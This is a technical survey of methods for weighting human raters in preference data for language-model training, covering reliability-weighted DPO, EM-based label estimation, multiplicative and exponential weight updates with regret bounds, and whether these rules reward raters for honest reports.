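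Most of the gain comes from the estimated labels. The multipliers alone did worse than ordinary DPO on two of the three measures, but they added about a point when combined with the estimated labels.

Across both models, both datasets and all three training methods, the full method beat the baseline in 32 of 36 such comparisons and trailed it in 4. Huang and colleagues mark 15 of the gains as statistically significant. Ten of those 15 involve SimPO, which sometimes did badly without the reliability method. On HelpSteer2, SimPO alone lowered the Llama model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.61% to 12.31%. Adding the reliability method raised it to 25.60%, still below the rate with no preference training. With DPO and IPO, the effect is usually one or two points.

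Some of that gain may come from discarding difficult comparisons. On MultiPref, the estimation step classed 29.03% of comparisons as ties, against 12.27% for the unweighted vote, and so removed 1,753 more comparisons from training. Removing the labels that raters said they were least confident about helped less, as the table shows. A stricter test would remove the same number of comparisons, choosing those with the closest unweighted votes, to show whether knowing who the raters are adds anything.

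The reliability scores also have weaknesses. On MultiPref they average 0.646 and mostly fall between 0.5 and 0.8, and the raters below 0.4 were mainly people who had labelled very little. With four ratings per comparison, the average rater labelled about 184 comparisons, but two raters picked at random had only two or three in common, so each score depends on small overlaps linking many raters. HelpSteer2 does not identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each rating's position in the list, from 0 to 5, as a rater. The six positions had different patterns, with scores from 0.479 to 0.699, but a systematic order in the file could produce those patterns even if no position corresponded to one rater.

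They also argue that estimating answers and reliability together avoids penalising raters who get ambiguous comparisons, but the maximization step seems to penalise them, at least when there are two possible answers. A comparison with γ = 0.5 counts as half a match whichever answer the rater chose. A rater who is right on 50 clear comparisons and also gets 50 evenly balanced ones has an estimated accuracy of 0.75, while one who is right on 100 clear comparisons has an estimated accuracy of 1. The plain model has no term for difficulty, so a developer who sends the hardest prompts to the best raters will lower those raters' scores.

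### Weighting comparisons instead of raters

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use nearly the same likelihood as Crowd-BT but attach the reliability to each comparison and ignore who labelled it. Let P be the probability that the model in training assigns to the label the rater gave, and let v, from 0 to 1, be the comparison's reliability:

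probability of the label = v × P + (1 − v) × (1 − P)

With v = 1, this is ordinary DPO. At v = 0.5, the probability is one half regardless of the model's output, so the model learns nothing from the comparison. At v = 0, training uses the reversed label. Luo and colleagues point out that using one such weight per rater would give Crowd-BT.

If each label's weight v could vary freely, the method could fit any dataset by lowering weights, so Luo and colleagues penalize moving v below 1. They first train with ordinary DPO and measure how far the model disagrees with each label, in units of the typical spread of its margins. Labels that the model supports or only mildly contradicts keep v = 1 exactly. The penalty stops growing once v is low enough, so v can fall to 0 for a label that the model strongly contradicts.

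For example, suppose the penalty starts to let v fall at one unit of disagreement and stops growing once v reaches 0.5, and the model disagrees with a label by two units (P = 12%). If the disagreement stays the same between passes, v falls from 1 to 0.73, then 0.56, 0.26, and 0. From then on, the model trains on the opposite of the rater's label.

Luo and colleagues compared the method with DPO, with corrections that assume one error rate for the whole dataset, and with recent robust variants that adjust individual comparisons. In simulations it had the lowest average estimation error. They also used it to fine-tune a language model on data with 10% to 30% of the labels reversed. The win rate did not fall as that share grew. It matched that of the strongest recent competitor and was higher than that of DPO trained on the clean labels. The comparison with DPO suggests that the weights do more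 than undo the reversals, perhaps because the clean data already contain doubtful labels. Deliberate reversals are easier to detect than a habit that many raters share, because the model would learn the habit and its predictions would then agree with those raters' labels.

The paper proves a limit on how well any test can tell whether a single label was reversed. Even if the true score gap d were known, and a reversed label were as likely as a correct one, the best possible test would misclassify the label with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|). At a gap of 0.8 that is 31%, because 31% of careful people would choose the response with the lower true score. Identifying every reversed label among n comparisons requires gaps on the order of ln n. For a dataset the size of MultiPref, ln n is about 9.3, and at a gap that large 99.99% of people would prefer the same response.

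Luo and colleagues prove that their method recovers the direction of preference and identifies the reversed labels whose gaps are large enough, even when a fixed fraction of labels is wrong. The proof assumes linear scores and an initial DPO fit that already points in the right direction. As in the mirror solutions above, reversing every label and replacing each v by 1 − v leaves the fit unchanged. Starting from ordinary DPO leads to the solution that treats most labels as correct.

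For someone building a rater-weighting scheme, the main limitation is that a careless rater's next label starts again at full weight. A weight for each rater can draw on that person's whole record. If the correct answers were known, 184 labels would measure an accuracy of 0.65 with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, whereas the weight of a single comparison depends on one label and the model's estimate of whether that label is correct. Relying on the model's estimate also creates a circularity, which a later section discusses. The method can also harm a sincere dissenter more than a low rater weight would, because it can reverse the dissenting label.

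### Why joining the majority pays

All the methods that estimate reliability from agreement give raters a reason to agree. Hao and Duan prove this for a common form of EM with two rounds, in which a rater's weight is the estimated accuracy. All raters start at the same accuracy above one half, and a Beta prior describes what the system assumed about them before seeing any choices. With the prior Beta(1,1), which amounts to having already seen one right and one wrong answer, the new accuracy after one comparison is

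(1 + the probability that the rater's choice was right) / 3

Suppose five raters each start with an accuracy of 0.7, and four choose the first response. If the fifth also chooses it, the odds in its favour are (7/3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so γ is 0.986 and the fifth rater's new accuracy is 0.66. If the fifth chooses the second response, the odds in favour of the first are (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, so γ is 0.927. The fifth rater's choice then has a probability of only 0.073 of being right, and their new accuracy is 0.36. Because that is below one half, their vote in the next round would count against the response they choose.

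The proof compares joining the other raters by always choosing the first response with choosing it at random with probability q, the rater's belief that it is better. At q = 0.3, the random strategy has an expected accuracy of 0.45, against 0.66 for joining the others, and joining does better for every q below 1. The proof treats the random strategy as honest, which is an odd definition. A rater who simply picks the response that seems better would choose the second at q = 0.3 and have an expected accuracy of 0.36, so the advantage of joining is even larger for raters who disagree with the majority.

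Whether the low mark is unfair depends on what the other four raters know. If all five judge independently and are each right 70% of the time, a rater who disagrees with the other four is wrong 93% of the time. Answering honestly can also be the best strategy when raters have only their own impressions to go on. A rater with accuracy 0.7 who thinks the first response is better should expect each of the others to choose it 58% of the time, so the honest choice is also the best guess about the majority. Raters have an incentive to conform when they can predict the others' choices from something else, such as knowing that most people on the platform pick the longer answer.

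Hao and Duan's second result is that EM's regret can equal T, the number of rounds. In their construction, one rater is always right and the others, at least two of them, are always wrong. EM converges on the majority's answer, so the system's squared loss is 1 in every round, while the best single rater's loss is 0. With five raters, regret after 100 rounds is 100. Plain averaging would have produced a regret of 64, because it keeps a fifth of its weight on the right answer.

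The proof shows only that EM can end this way, since EM has several stationary points and its path depends on the starting values. If the estimated accuracy starts at 0.9 for the lone accurate rater and 0.6 for the four others, the first pass gives that rater's answers a probability of 64%, the second gives 95%, and EM settles on the right answers with almost no regret. But a developer who knew to start there would not need EM. With the usual start of 0.7 for all five, the first pass already gives the wrong answers a probability of 93%, so we should expect the unfavourable run in this construction.

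The example is extreme because the majority is always wrong. A few gold questions would be enough to reveal this, because the four raters would fail them all and the lone rater would pass. The three raters who always chose the longer response are a more realistic danger, since they would answer 70% of the same questions correctly.

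## Updating the weights after each round

EM has to infer the right answers because the system never observes them. When a reference signal is available, such as road sensor readings, the system can score each rater directly and needs only a rule for turning scores into weights. Hao and Duan proposed such a rule in 2024, and their 2026 paper keeps it unchanged.

### The linear update

Every rater starts with a weight of 1. Each round then has four steps.

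1. The raters report on every comparison in the batch, and the system averages their reports by share.
2. The developer trains the model on these combined preferences and waits for p.
3. The system computes each rater's squared loss on every comparison and takes the mean over the batch, ℓ, which lies between 0 and 1.
4. The system multiplies each rater's weight by 1 − α × ℓ, where the step size α is a small positive number, the same for everyone.

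With α = 0.05, a rater with a mean loss of 0.04 keeps 99.8% of their weight in that round, and one with a mean loss of 0.64 keeps 96.8%. Accurate raters therefore gain a larger share of the total weight, even though no individual weight ever rises. Because the weight falls linearly with the loss, raters maximize their expected weight by minimizing their expected loss, which they do under squared loss by reporting honestly.

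The five raters from the first section reported 1.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 on a comparison with p = 1. The table shows what happens if every round repeats that comparison with α = 0.053, the theory's recommended value for five raters and 500 rounds.

| Rounds completed | Rater A's share | Combined preference | System's loss in the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.48 | 0.270 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.55 | 0.205 |
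| 50 | 43% | 0.65 | 0.120 |
| 100 | 66% | 0.81 | 0.037 |
| 200 | 91% | 0.95 | 0.002 |

Over 500 rounds, total regret is about 15, compared with 135 with equal weights. About 13 of the 15 comes from the first 100 rounds.

Online-learning researchers know this rule as the multiplicative weights update, and Hao and Duan were not the first to adapt it to people who might misreport. Sadeghi and Fazel (2023), in *No-Regret Online Prediction with Strategic Experts*, describe the weighted-score update, which Freeman and colleagues published in 2020. It works on shares instead of weights:

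new share = old share × (1 − η × (rater's loss − average loss))

The average here is weighted by the raters' shares. Raters in effect bet their shares on their forecasts, and share moves from those with above-average losses to those with below-average losses, so the shares always add up to 1. The regret bound is also of order √(T ln N), where N is the number of raters. In the first round of the example, with η = 0.053, rater A's share rises from 0.2 to 0.2037 under this rule and to 0.2038 under the linear update. The choice between the two rules matters mostly for raters' incentives.

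### Equal weights and the median

Hao and Duan prove that equal weights can produce linear regret by constructing a bad case. One rater reports p exactly on every comparison, and the others are so wrong that the plain average has a squared loss of at least 0.5. The best single rater has no loss, so the regret after T rounds is at least T/2. This takes four or more raters, because with three the accurate report keeps the average at most 2/3 away from p. Milder errors also give linear regret with a smaller constant, such as the 0.27 per round in the example. The proof does not show that equal weights usually fail, since raters' errors may also cancel.

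The other baseline is the median, which uses the middle report and so limits the effect of a single extreme one. If rater E's report drops from 0.2 to 0, the average falls by 0.04 and the median stays at 0.4. The bad case for the median is similar, with one perfect rater and a middle report whose squared loss is at least 0.5. The median also does worse than the average in the five-rater example, with a loss of 0.36, because it doesn't depend on how far A's report lies from the others.

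With an even number of raters, Hao and Duan use the lower of the two middle reports as the median, so the result depends on the order of the responses. If two raters report 0.9 and 0.3, the median is 0.3. If the developer had swapped the responses, the same raters would have reported 0.1 and 0.7, and the median of 0.1 would have meant 0.9 in favour of the original first response. Taking the midpoint of the two middle reports avoids this.

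The two papers disagree about whether the median is truthful. The 2024 paper says it is not, because a rater has influence only when their report is the median. If everyone else reports 0.5, anyone who reports another number has no influence, so raters can settle on any common number whatever they believe. The 2026 paper cites Moulin's classical result that the median is truthful when each person wants the outcome as close as possible to their own belief. Its formal result on the median is only that regret can be linear even if everyone is honest, yet its conclusion lists the median among the untruthful schemes.

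Both positions can be right, because they assume raters have different goals. Suppose four raters report 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, and a fifth rater's honest rating is 0.8. The median is 0.4 whether the fifth reports 0.8 or 1, and a report below 0.4 would move it further from 0.8. A rater who wants the model to share their taste gains nothing by lying. A rater who wants the system to use their report should instead guess the median. For questions of taste, the first goal seems at least as plausible, which makes the median a better baseline than the 2024 paper suggests.

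### Proving the regret bound

Hao and Duan's main theorem says that if

α = (2/3) × √(2 ln N / T)

then the regret of the linear update is at most 3 × √(T ln N / 2). The proof tracks W, the sum of all the weights, which starts at N. It finds a lower and an upper limit for the logarithm of the final W and compares them.

*The lower limit.* The final W is at least as large as the best rater's final weight, which is the product of that rater's factors 1 − α × ℓ over all rounds. For any x between 0 and one half, ln(1 − x) is at least −x − x². If L* is the best rater's total loss, then

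ln(final W) ≥ −α × L* − α² × T

The last term treats every one of the best rater's losses as if it were 1 when squared, which is very pessimistic.

*The upper limit.* Each round multiplies W by 1 − α × A, where A is the average of the raters' losses in that round, counted by share. Because 1 − x is never more than e^−x, the logarithm of W falls by at least α × A. Hao and Duan get there through Hoeffding's lemma, an inequality about averages of exponentials, which adds α²/8 per round:

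ln(final W) ≤ ln N − α × (sum of A over all rounds) + α² × T / 8

*Combining them.* The lower limit cannot exceed the upper one. Rearranging and dividing by α gives

(sum of A) − L* ≤ ln N / α + 9 × α × T / 8

Squared loss is convex, so the squared error of an average is never more than the average of the squared errors. The system's loss in each round is therefore at most A, and the regret is at most the right-hand side above.

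*Choosing α.* The term ln N / α is large when α is small, because the system is then slow to find the best rater. The other term grows with α, because large steps make the system overreact. The theorem's α makes the two terms equal. Each is then (3/2) × √(T ln N / 2), and the bound is their sum.

The proof requires α to be below one half, which for five raters means at least six rounds. The developer also has to choose T beforehand. If the project runs longer than T rounds, developers usually reset the weights and start again with T doubled. This multiplies the bound by at most 3.4 but discards the raters' records at each reset.

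The simpler inequality already gives the upper limit, so Hoeffding's lemma is unnecessary. Without the lemma's extra term, setting α = √(ln N / T) gives a bound of 2√(T ln N), about 6% lower.

The convexity step adds much more slack. In the first round of the example, the average of the raters' losses is 0.348, while the system's loss is 0.270. The difference, 0.078, is the variance of the five reports, so the slack is largest when the raters disagree most.

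### What the bound is worth

The table applies the theorem to five raters, with one weight update a week.

| Rounds T | Step size α | Bound on total regret | Bound per round | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.267 | 12 | 0.60 | 5 months |
| 100 | 0.120 | 27 | 0.27 | 2 years |
| 500 | 0.053 | 60 | 0.12 | nearly 10 years |
| 2,900 | 0.022 | 145 | 0.05 | over 55 years |

The bound becomes useful only after about 116 rounds, when it falls below 0.25, the loss from always answering 0.5. Hao and Duan's language-model experiment ran for 20 rounds, so the theorem cannot explain its results. Adding raters raises the bound comparatively little, because it depends on the logarithm of their number. With 100 raters instead of five, a guarantee of 0.05 per round takes about 8,300 rounds instead of 2,900.

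These figures are guarantees for the worst possible sequence of outcomes, including raters whose accuracy shifts in the most misleading way, so actual regret can be lower. In the repeated example, it was a quarter of the bound after 500 rounds. If accuracy is stable, a batch of 1,000 comparisons gives a rater's mean loss with a standard error of at most 0.016, and the developer could spot a clearly better rater in the first week. The linear update can't use this extra precision because it depends only on the mean loss over the batch. A round of 1,000 comparisons therefore moves the weights no further than a round of one comparison, and at α = 0.053 no rater can lose more than 5.3% of their weight in a round.

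A closer look at the lower limit suggests a remedy. Every loss is at most 1, so its square is at most the loss itself, and the term α² × T can become α² × L*. Leaving out the Hoeffding term as well,

regret ≤ ln N / α + α × L*

The bound is much smaller when the best rater has a low average loss. If a developer can count on at least one of five raters having an average loss of 0.04 or less, α = 0.5 gives a bound of 3.2 plus 0.02 per round, which averages 0.05 per round after about 108 rounds.

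A developer with no such knowledge can add an artificial rater who always reports 0.5 and so always loses 0.25. The best rater's average loss then can't exceed 0.25, and with α chosen to match, the bound on total regret becomes √(T ln 6) for five real raters. This bound falls to 0.05 per round after about 720 rounds, a quarter of the number the theorem requires. The artificial rater adds only one row to the table of weights.

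### The exponential update

The older and better-known rule, often called Hedge, multiplies each weight by exp(−η × ℓ). For small steps the two rules are almost the same, because e^−x is close to 1 − x. But under squared loss, the exponential rule has a regret bound that does not grow with T.

*Averaging Expert Predictions* (Kivinen and Warmuth, 1999) gives a regret bound of (ln N)/2 for Vladimir Vovk's algorithm with squared loss and N raters, which is essentially the best possible. For five raters the bound is 0.8, however long the project runs. Vovk's algorithm uses exponential weights but combines the predictions by a more complicated formula than an average. Kivinen and Warmuth study a simpler version that uses the weighted average, as a preference-learning system would. A regret bound of 2 ln N for this version can be proved in a few lines.

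Set η = 0.5. As a function of the report r, exp(−η × (r − p)²) is then concave over the whole range from 0 to 1, which means that its average over several reports is never more than its value at the average report. In each round, W is multiplied by exactly such an average, counted by share, so the factor is at most exp(−η × the system's loss). Over all rounds,

final W ≤ N × exp(−η × the system's total loss)

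The final W is also at least the best rater's weight, exp(−η × L*). Putting the two together gives

system's total loss − L* ≤ ln N / η = 2 ln N

The same η works when ℓ is the mean over a batch. For five raters, total regret is at most 3.2, so average regret is at most 0.05 per round after 65 rounds. In the repeated five-rater example, total regret is about 1.7.

This proof uses the reduction in loss that the convexity step discarded. The weights matter only when raters disagree, and under squared loss, averaging their differing reports reduces the system's loss enough to offset the time spent finding the best rater. The absolute difference between r and p lacks the curvature that makes this possible, and Kivinen and Warmuth note that only weaker bounds are possible for it.

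The linear update cannot match this with a large fixed step. A linear weight depends on how evenly a rater's losses are spread as well as on their total, whereas an exponential weight depends only on the total. Suppose a steady rater always reports 0.5 and loses 0.25 each round, while a bold rater always reports 0 or 1 and is right 76% of the time, for an average loss of 0.24. With α = 0.5, the steady rater keeps 87.5% of their weight each round. The bold rater keeps all of it after a right answer and half after a wrong one. After 100 rounds the steady rater's weight is about 27 times as large, so the slightly worse forecaster has most of the weight. With α = 0.053, the bold rater ends up with the larger weight. A smaller gap between the two would need a smaller step, which is why the theorem's α shrinks as T grows.

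| Method, with five raters | Rounds to guarantee 0.05 per round | At one round a week |
|---|---|---|
| Linear update, Hao and Duan's bound | 2,900 | over 55 years |
| Linear update with an artificial rater at 0.5 | 720 | 14 years |
| Linear update, best rater's average loss at most 0.04 | 108 | 2 years |
| Exponential update, η = 0.5 | 65 | 15 months |

A serious drawback of the exponential update is that it sometimes rewards raters for misreporting, as Hao and Duan prove. Its bound compares the system with the best rater's reports, which are as good as that rater's beliefs only if the rater is honest. Hao and Duan also prove that the linear update does not reward misreporting when raters want the largest expected total weight. The choice therefore depends on how much raters would distort their reports. If they are likely to be honest anyway, for instance because they never learn their weights,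 the linear update gives up a great deal for a protection that the developer may not need.

### Learning the best combination of raters

All these bounds compare the system with a single rater. *Online Mixture of Experts* (Liu and Etesami, 2025) instead uses the best possible vote as the benchmark, because a combination of experts can be more accurate than its best member. The experts in the paper are language models answering questions, but the method would work the same way with human raters and a reference signal.

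Suppose one rater is right 90% of the time and four others are each right 70% of the time, all independently. A simple majority of the five is right 89.0% of the time, slightly less than the best rater alone. The log-odds weights from the discussion of Dawid–Skene are 2.20 for the best rater and 0.85 for each of the others, so the best rater's answer stands unless all four others oppose it. This weighted vote is right 91.7% of the time, whereas a scheme that moves all the weight to one rater is right at most 90% of the time.

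Liu and Etesami give two algorithms that first estimate each expert's accuracy from past answers, with a margin of error that shrinks as answers accumulate. One of them, successive expert elimination, searches for the best committee in which every member has one vote. It starts with all the experts. When the margins of error of two experts no longer overlap, it checks whether including the weaker one and everyone ranked below would improve the committee's accuracy, and drops them if not. It can drop experts from the bottom of the ranking because the best committee always consists of the most accurate experts.

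The other algorithm keeps every expert and learns vote weights. In each round it adds the margin of error to each accuracy estimate, which raises the estimates most for experts with short records. It then computes the weights that would make the vote most accurate if these raised estimates were correct, takes the vote, and updates the estimates when the scores come in. The log-odds formula gives the weights directly when there are two possible answers. With more answers, the algorithm has to search every pattern of right and wrong experts, over a million for 20 experts, and Liu and Etesami acknowledge that this limits the method to small groups.

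Regret is the gap in expected accuracy between the best possible vote and the algorithm's vote, added up over rounds. For weighted voting, it grows no faster than √(N T ln T). For elimination, the bound is proportional to N ln T / ε², where ε is the smallest difference in accuracy between any two experts, so it is very weak when two experts are almost equally accurate. By the paper's formula, if two experts' accuracies differ by 5 percentage points, telling them apart with 95% confidence can take about 14,000 scored answers from each. But each round is a single question, so a rater who labels 1,000 comparisons a week would reach that number in about 14 weeks.

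In a simulation with 20 experts, elimination reached 98.0% accuracy, against 99.2% for the best committee. With nine language models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, weighted voting reached 92.7%, the highest accuracy possible for a vote. The main results compare these methods with other trial-and-error algorithms but not with the best single expert, so they don't show how much combining the experts helped.

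Both algorithms calculate a committee's accuracy as if its members made independent errors. Liu and Etesami argue that their guarantees also hold for correlated experts, because the algorithms use only each expert's own accuracy. That seems wrong for the accuracy of the final vote, which is the result a developer cares about. Suppose six raters always choose the longer response, which is the better one 70% of the time, while Dee and Eli from the earlier example judge independently and are each right 90% of the time. The six have a combined weight of 5.08, against 4.39 for Dee and Eli, so the vote always follows length and is right 70% of the time. Counting the six as one voter would raise this to 93.6%. A developer with the reference signal can check for such groups by looking at whether raters are wrong on the same comparisons.

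Liu and Etesami don't consider experts who misreport. This matters little for language models with no stake in their weights, but human raters might misreport. If human raters only want a high accuracy score, they should still vote for the response they think more likely to match p, so this scheme does not obviously tempt them to lie. It does collect less information, because a rater who is 55% sure casts the same vote as one who is 95% sure.

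### When the best single rater is the wrong target

On factual questions, matching the best rater is a sensible minimum, because there is a right answer and a rater who finds it more often deserves more trust. Liu and Etesami object only that a combination of raters might do even better.

On questions of taste, the best single rater is a doubtful target. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer concise answers and 40 prefer detailed ones, and each reports their own taste as 1 for concise or 0 for detailed. Customers split the same way, and p is the choice of one customer picked at random. The plain average of the reports is 0.6, which is exactly the probability that this customer prefers the concise answer, and its expected loss is 0.24. A rater who prefers concise answers has an expected loss of 0.4, and one who prefers detail has 0.6, so even the best single rater does much worse than the average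 of all the reports.

The linear update nevertheless moves toward that rater. With large batches and the theorem's recommended α of 0.09 for 100 raters and 500 rounds, the combined preference rises from 0.6 to 0.79 after 50 rounds, 0.91 after 100 and practically 1 after 500. The expected loss rises with it, from 0.24 to 0.28, 0.34 and finally 0.40. Regret is never positive, so the theorem holds throughout, but the system forecasts worse than it did before any updates. It also ends up training on the tastes of the 60 alone. The exponential update would do the same, because it also favors the raters with the lowest individual loss.

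If the raters had forecast customers' choices instead of reporting their own tastes, all of them would have said 0.6 and the weights would hardly have changed.

If the raters do report their own tastes, a developer can guard against the drift by adding another artificial rater that always reports the equal-weight average of the real raters. The regret bounds then apply to that average as well, with N + 1 in place of N. Under the exponential update, the system's total loss could exceed that of plain averaging by at most 2 ln 101, or 9.2, over any number of rounds. Under the linear update in this example, the artificial rater would hold about 97% of the total weight after 500 rounds, and the combined preference would be about 0.61. The real raters' own weights would not change, since each depends only on that rater's reports and the reference signal. This safeguard works only if the real raters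 resemble the customers. If 60% of raters but only 30% of customers preferred concise answers, the plain average would be a poor forecast too, and the developer would have to choose which group the model should serve.

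## Checking that honest reports pay

Under Hao and Duan's threshold rule, introduced in the first section, a rater who believes 0.6 doubles their expected weight by reporting 0.8. The same is true of any belief q between 0.5 and 0.8, because the expected weight is q/2 for an honest report and q for a report of 0.8. If all raters worked this out, the system would receive hardly any reports between 0.2 and 0.8, and it could not tell a rater who is 55% sure from one who is 80% sure.

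A developer can test any rule by writing down what the rater wants, calculating its expected value for each possible report, and checking whether that value is highest when the rater reports their true belief. The result depends on the update rule and on what the rater is assumed to want, which is harder to know.

### The linear update

Since a rater with belief q expects a squared loss of (r − q)² + q(1 − q), the linear update turns a weight w into an expected new weight of

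w × (1 − α × [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)])

Reporting r instead of q therefore lowers the expected weight by w × α × (r − q)². With α = 0.053, a rater with q = 0.8 expects to keep 99.15% of their weight by reporting 0.8 and 99.10% by reporting 0.9.

The argument also holds for a batch of comparisons, because the update uses the mean loss, and the expected value of a mean is the mean of the expected values even if the outcomes are dependent. Hao and Duan argue that a lower weight now means a lower weight in every later round, so honesty also maximizes the total over the whole project.

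That last step relies on the unstated assumption that the rater cannot learn from the current outcome how predictable later rounds will be. Suppose a rater thinks a road is equally likely to be congested or clear. If it is congested, long roadworks have begun and the next 100 rounds will be easy to forecast, with an average loss of 0.04. If it is clear, they will be harder, with an average loss of 0.16. At α = 0.053, the rater's weights over those 100 rounds add up to about 90 times the current weight in the first case and 68 times in the second. Current weight therefore matters more to the rater if the road is congested, so the best reported probability of congestion is 90/(90 + 68) = 0.57 instead of 0.5. Such links are probably rare across a varied set of prompts, but traffic jams and busy radio channels tend to persist.

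Mortazavi, Lin and Mehta (2024), in *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning*, trace the result to 2017 work by Tim Roughgarden and Okke Schrijvers. They considered raters who look one round ahead, for whom the linear update is truthful with any proper scoring rule. Hao and Duan's contribution is to apply it to preference labelling and to raters who look further ahead.

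### The exponential update

Under the exponential update, a rater who starts with a weight of 1 has an expected new weight of

q × exp(−η(1 − r)²) + (1 − q) × exp(−ηr²)

Hao and Duan show that this expression is still rising at r = q when q is above one half, and falling when q is below it, so a slightly more extreme report always does better. Setting the slope to zero gives the best report exactly:

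logit r = logit q + η(2r − 1)

Logit x means ln(x/(1 − x)), the log-odds. The extra term is zero for an undecided rater and pushes every other rater's report away from 0.5. This happens because weight falls exponentially with loss, so each further unit of loss removes less weight than the one before. A rater will therefore risk a large loss for a better chance of a very small loss.

| Learning rate η | Best report for a belief of 0.8 | Gain in expected weight over honesty |
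|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.1% |
| 0.053 | 0.805 | 0.0001% |

At η = 0.5, a rater's best report exaggerates their belief by at most about 0.052. The exaggeration at a belief of 0.8 is close to this maximum, and raters who are nearly certain or nearly undecided exaggerate much less.

The formula and Hao and Duan's proof both cover a round with a single comparison. In a batch, the update uses the mean loss, so if a round has 20 comparisons with unrelated outcomes, each has an effective learning rate of η/20. At η = 0.5, the best report for a belief of 0.8 then drops from 0.85 to about 0.802, and with 1,000 comparisons the exaggeration is only about 0.00005. The full exaggeration returns only if the outcomes move together, for instance if all 20 questions concern the same road in the same hour.

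For raters who want weight, the exponential update looks like the better choice despite the incentive to exaggerate, because it learns much faster. If the raters' beliefs are well calibrated, meaning that outcomes they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time, an exaggeration of r − q adds (r − q)² to a rater's expected loss. This is at most 0.0027 per comparison at η = 0.5. For five raters, the expected regret measured against the best rater's beliefs is then at most 3.2 plus 0.0027 per round, or about 4.6 after 500 rounds. The tightest bound from the previous section for the linear update, with an artificial rater at 0.5, is about 30 after 500 rounds, and it becomes the lower of the two only after more than 200,000 rounds. Mortazavi and colleagues mention a related 2021 result by Rafael Frongillo and colleagues, who proved that the exponential update is approximately truthful and that this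 can be enough for low regret against raters' beliefs.

Hao and Duan's simulations seem to contradict this. With 50 raters and 20 comparisons a round, average regret fell as the number of rounds grew under the linear update but not under the exponential one. Both used the same step size, about 0.083 for 500 rounds. At that step size, the best report for a rater who believes 0.8 is at most 0.808, and the two updates treat the same reports almost identically, so exaggeration of that size can't explain the difference in regret. Either the simulated raters misreported much more than the exponential update rewards, or the two runs differed in some other way.

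The exponential update can even encourage honesty better than the linear one if raters dislike risk. Hao and Duan note that their guarantee covers raters who want the highest expected total weight, or any increasing function of that expected total, but that raters who dislike uncertain weights are much harder to handle. Suppose a rater finds halving the weight as bad as doubling it is good, and so maximizes the expected logarithm of the weight. The logarithm of an exponential weight is −η times the total loss, so this rater does best under the exponential update by reporting honestly. Under the linear update with α = 0.5, the same rater would report about 0.75 for a belief of 0.8. At α = 0.053 the best report is 0.795, which is as far from the belief as the 0.805 in the table above.

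### Weight and share

So far we have assumed that raters want more weight, but a rater's influence depends on their share of the total weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, argue that share also better describes what raters care about, because reputations are usually relative.

Under the linear update, a rater who wants a larger share of the total weight can sometimes gain by misreporting. Suppose two raters start with equal weights and α = 0.5. The second rater reports 0.5, so their weight becomes 0.875 whatever the outcome. The first rater believes the probability is 0.7.

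| | Honest report, 0.70 | Shaded report, 0.66 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight if p = 1 | 0.955 | 0.942 |
| Weight if p = 0 | 0.755 | 0.782 |
| Share if p = 1 | 52.2% | 51.8% |
| Share if p = 0 | 46.3% | 47.2% |
| Expected weight | 0.895 | 0.894 |
| Expected share | 50.43% | 50.45% |

A rater who understates their confidence lowers their expected weight but raises their expected share. The share is w/(w + 0.875), where w is the rater's weight, so each equal increase in weight adds less to the share than the last. The rater therefore does better by accepting a slightly lower weight when they are right in exchange for a higher weight when they are wrong, and the best report is 0.66.

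The direction of the misreport depends on the other raters. Freeman and colleagues give an example in which one rater believes 0.5 and everyone else reports 0. If the outcome is 1, the others lose a lot of weight, so the first rater's remaining weight is a larger share of the total. Accuracy therefore matters more to that rater when the outcome is 1. With five raters and a step size of 0.5, the rater's best report is about 0.58.

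These gains are small and shrink with the step size. At α = 0.053, the best reports in the two examples are 0.695 and 0.508. To gain from misreporting, a rater also needs a good idea of what the others will report, which someone labelling alone from home seldom has. Still, honesty isn't quite the best strategy under the linear update when raters compete for share, so a developer can't truthfully tell them it is.

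### Betting a little of the share

Freeman and colleagues solve this by treating the weights as money. In a *wagering mechanism*, each person makes a forecast and puts down a stake, and the mechanism redistributes the stakes once the outcome is known. In the one they adapt, someone with stake m receives

m × (1 − own loss + average loss)

The average weights each rater's loss by their stake. The payouts always add up to the total staked, and nobody can owe money. If each rater stakes their whole share, however, a rater with 20% who is completely wrong on one comparison while all the others are exactly right would drop to 4%, and could take a long time to recover.

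In the *weighted-score update* (formula in the previous section), raters therefore bet only a fraction η of their share each round and keep the rest. With η = 0.053, the unlucky rater's share drops from 20% to 19.2%.

The proof of truthfulness takes one more step than for the linear update, because the rater's own loss is also part of the average. If s is the rater's old share, the own loss counts once in full and once, with the opposite sign, at a fraction s. The new share is therefore

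s − η × s × (1 − s) × own loss + η × s × (the other raters' losses, each multiplied by that rater's share)

The rater's report affects only the middle term, which decreases linearly as the loss rises. Whatever the others report, the rater therefore gets the highest expected share by minimising the expected squared loss, which means reporting their true belief. In the two-rater example with η = 0.5, an honest report gives an expected share of 50.50%, while reporting 0.66 gives 50.48%.

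There may be few other ways to get this result. Mortazavi and colleagues point out that a rule must be a wagering mechanism with balanced payouts if it computes the new shares only from the old shares, the reports and the outcome, and is truthful for raters who want a larger share. Freeman and colleagues leave open whether a truthful rule could match the much lower regret of the exponential update under squared loss.

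They also ran the rules on forecasts from the news site FiveThirtyEight's competition on American football games. Each season had 267 games, and 302 people forecast every game of the 2018–19 season. The weighted-score update had almost the same regret as the linear update, and the exponential update had less than either. The experiment shows that truthfulness adds little regret compared with the linear update. It doesn't test whether people would have forecast differently under each rule, because all the rules received the same recorded forecasts.

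### Raters who look further ahead

The guarantee for the weighted-score update assumes that raters care only about their share in the next round. A rater who looks two rounds ahead can gain by misreporting, because the amount a rater can win or lose depends on s × (1 − s), where s is the rater's share, and this is largest when s is one half.

Freeman and colleagues prove this with two raters who start with equal shares. The first believes 0.7 in round one and 0.6 in round two. The second reports 0.4 and then 0, so the first rater expects to gain a good deal of share in round two and wants to enter it with a share close to one half. A slightly more cautious report in round one reduces large swings in that share. With η = 0.5, the best first report is 0.694 instead of 0.7, which raises the expected final share by about four millionths. They call the incentive very small, but they could not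 rule out larger ones in other cases.

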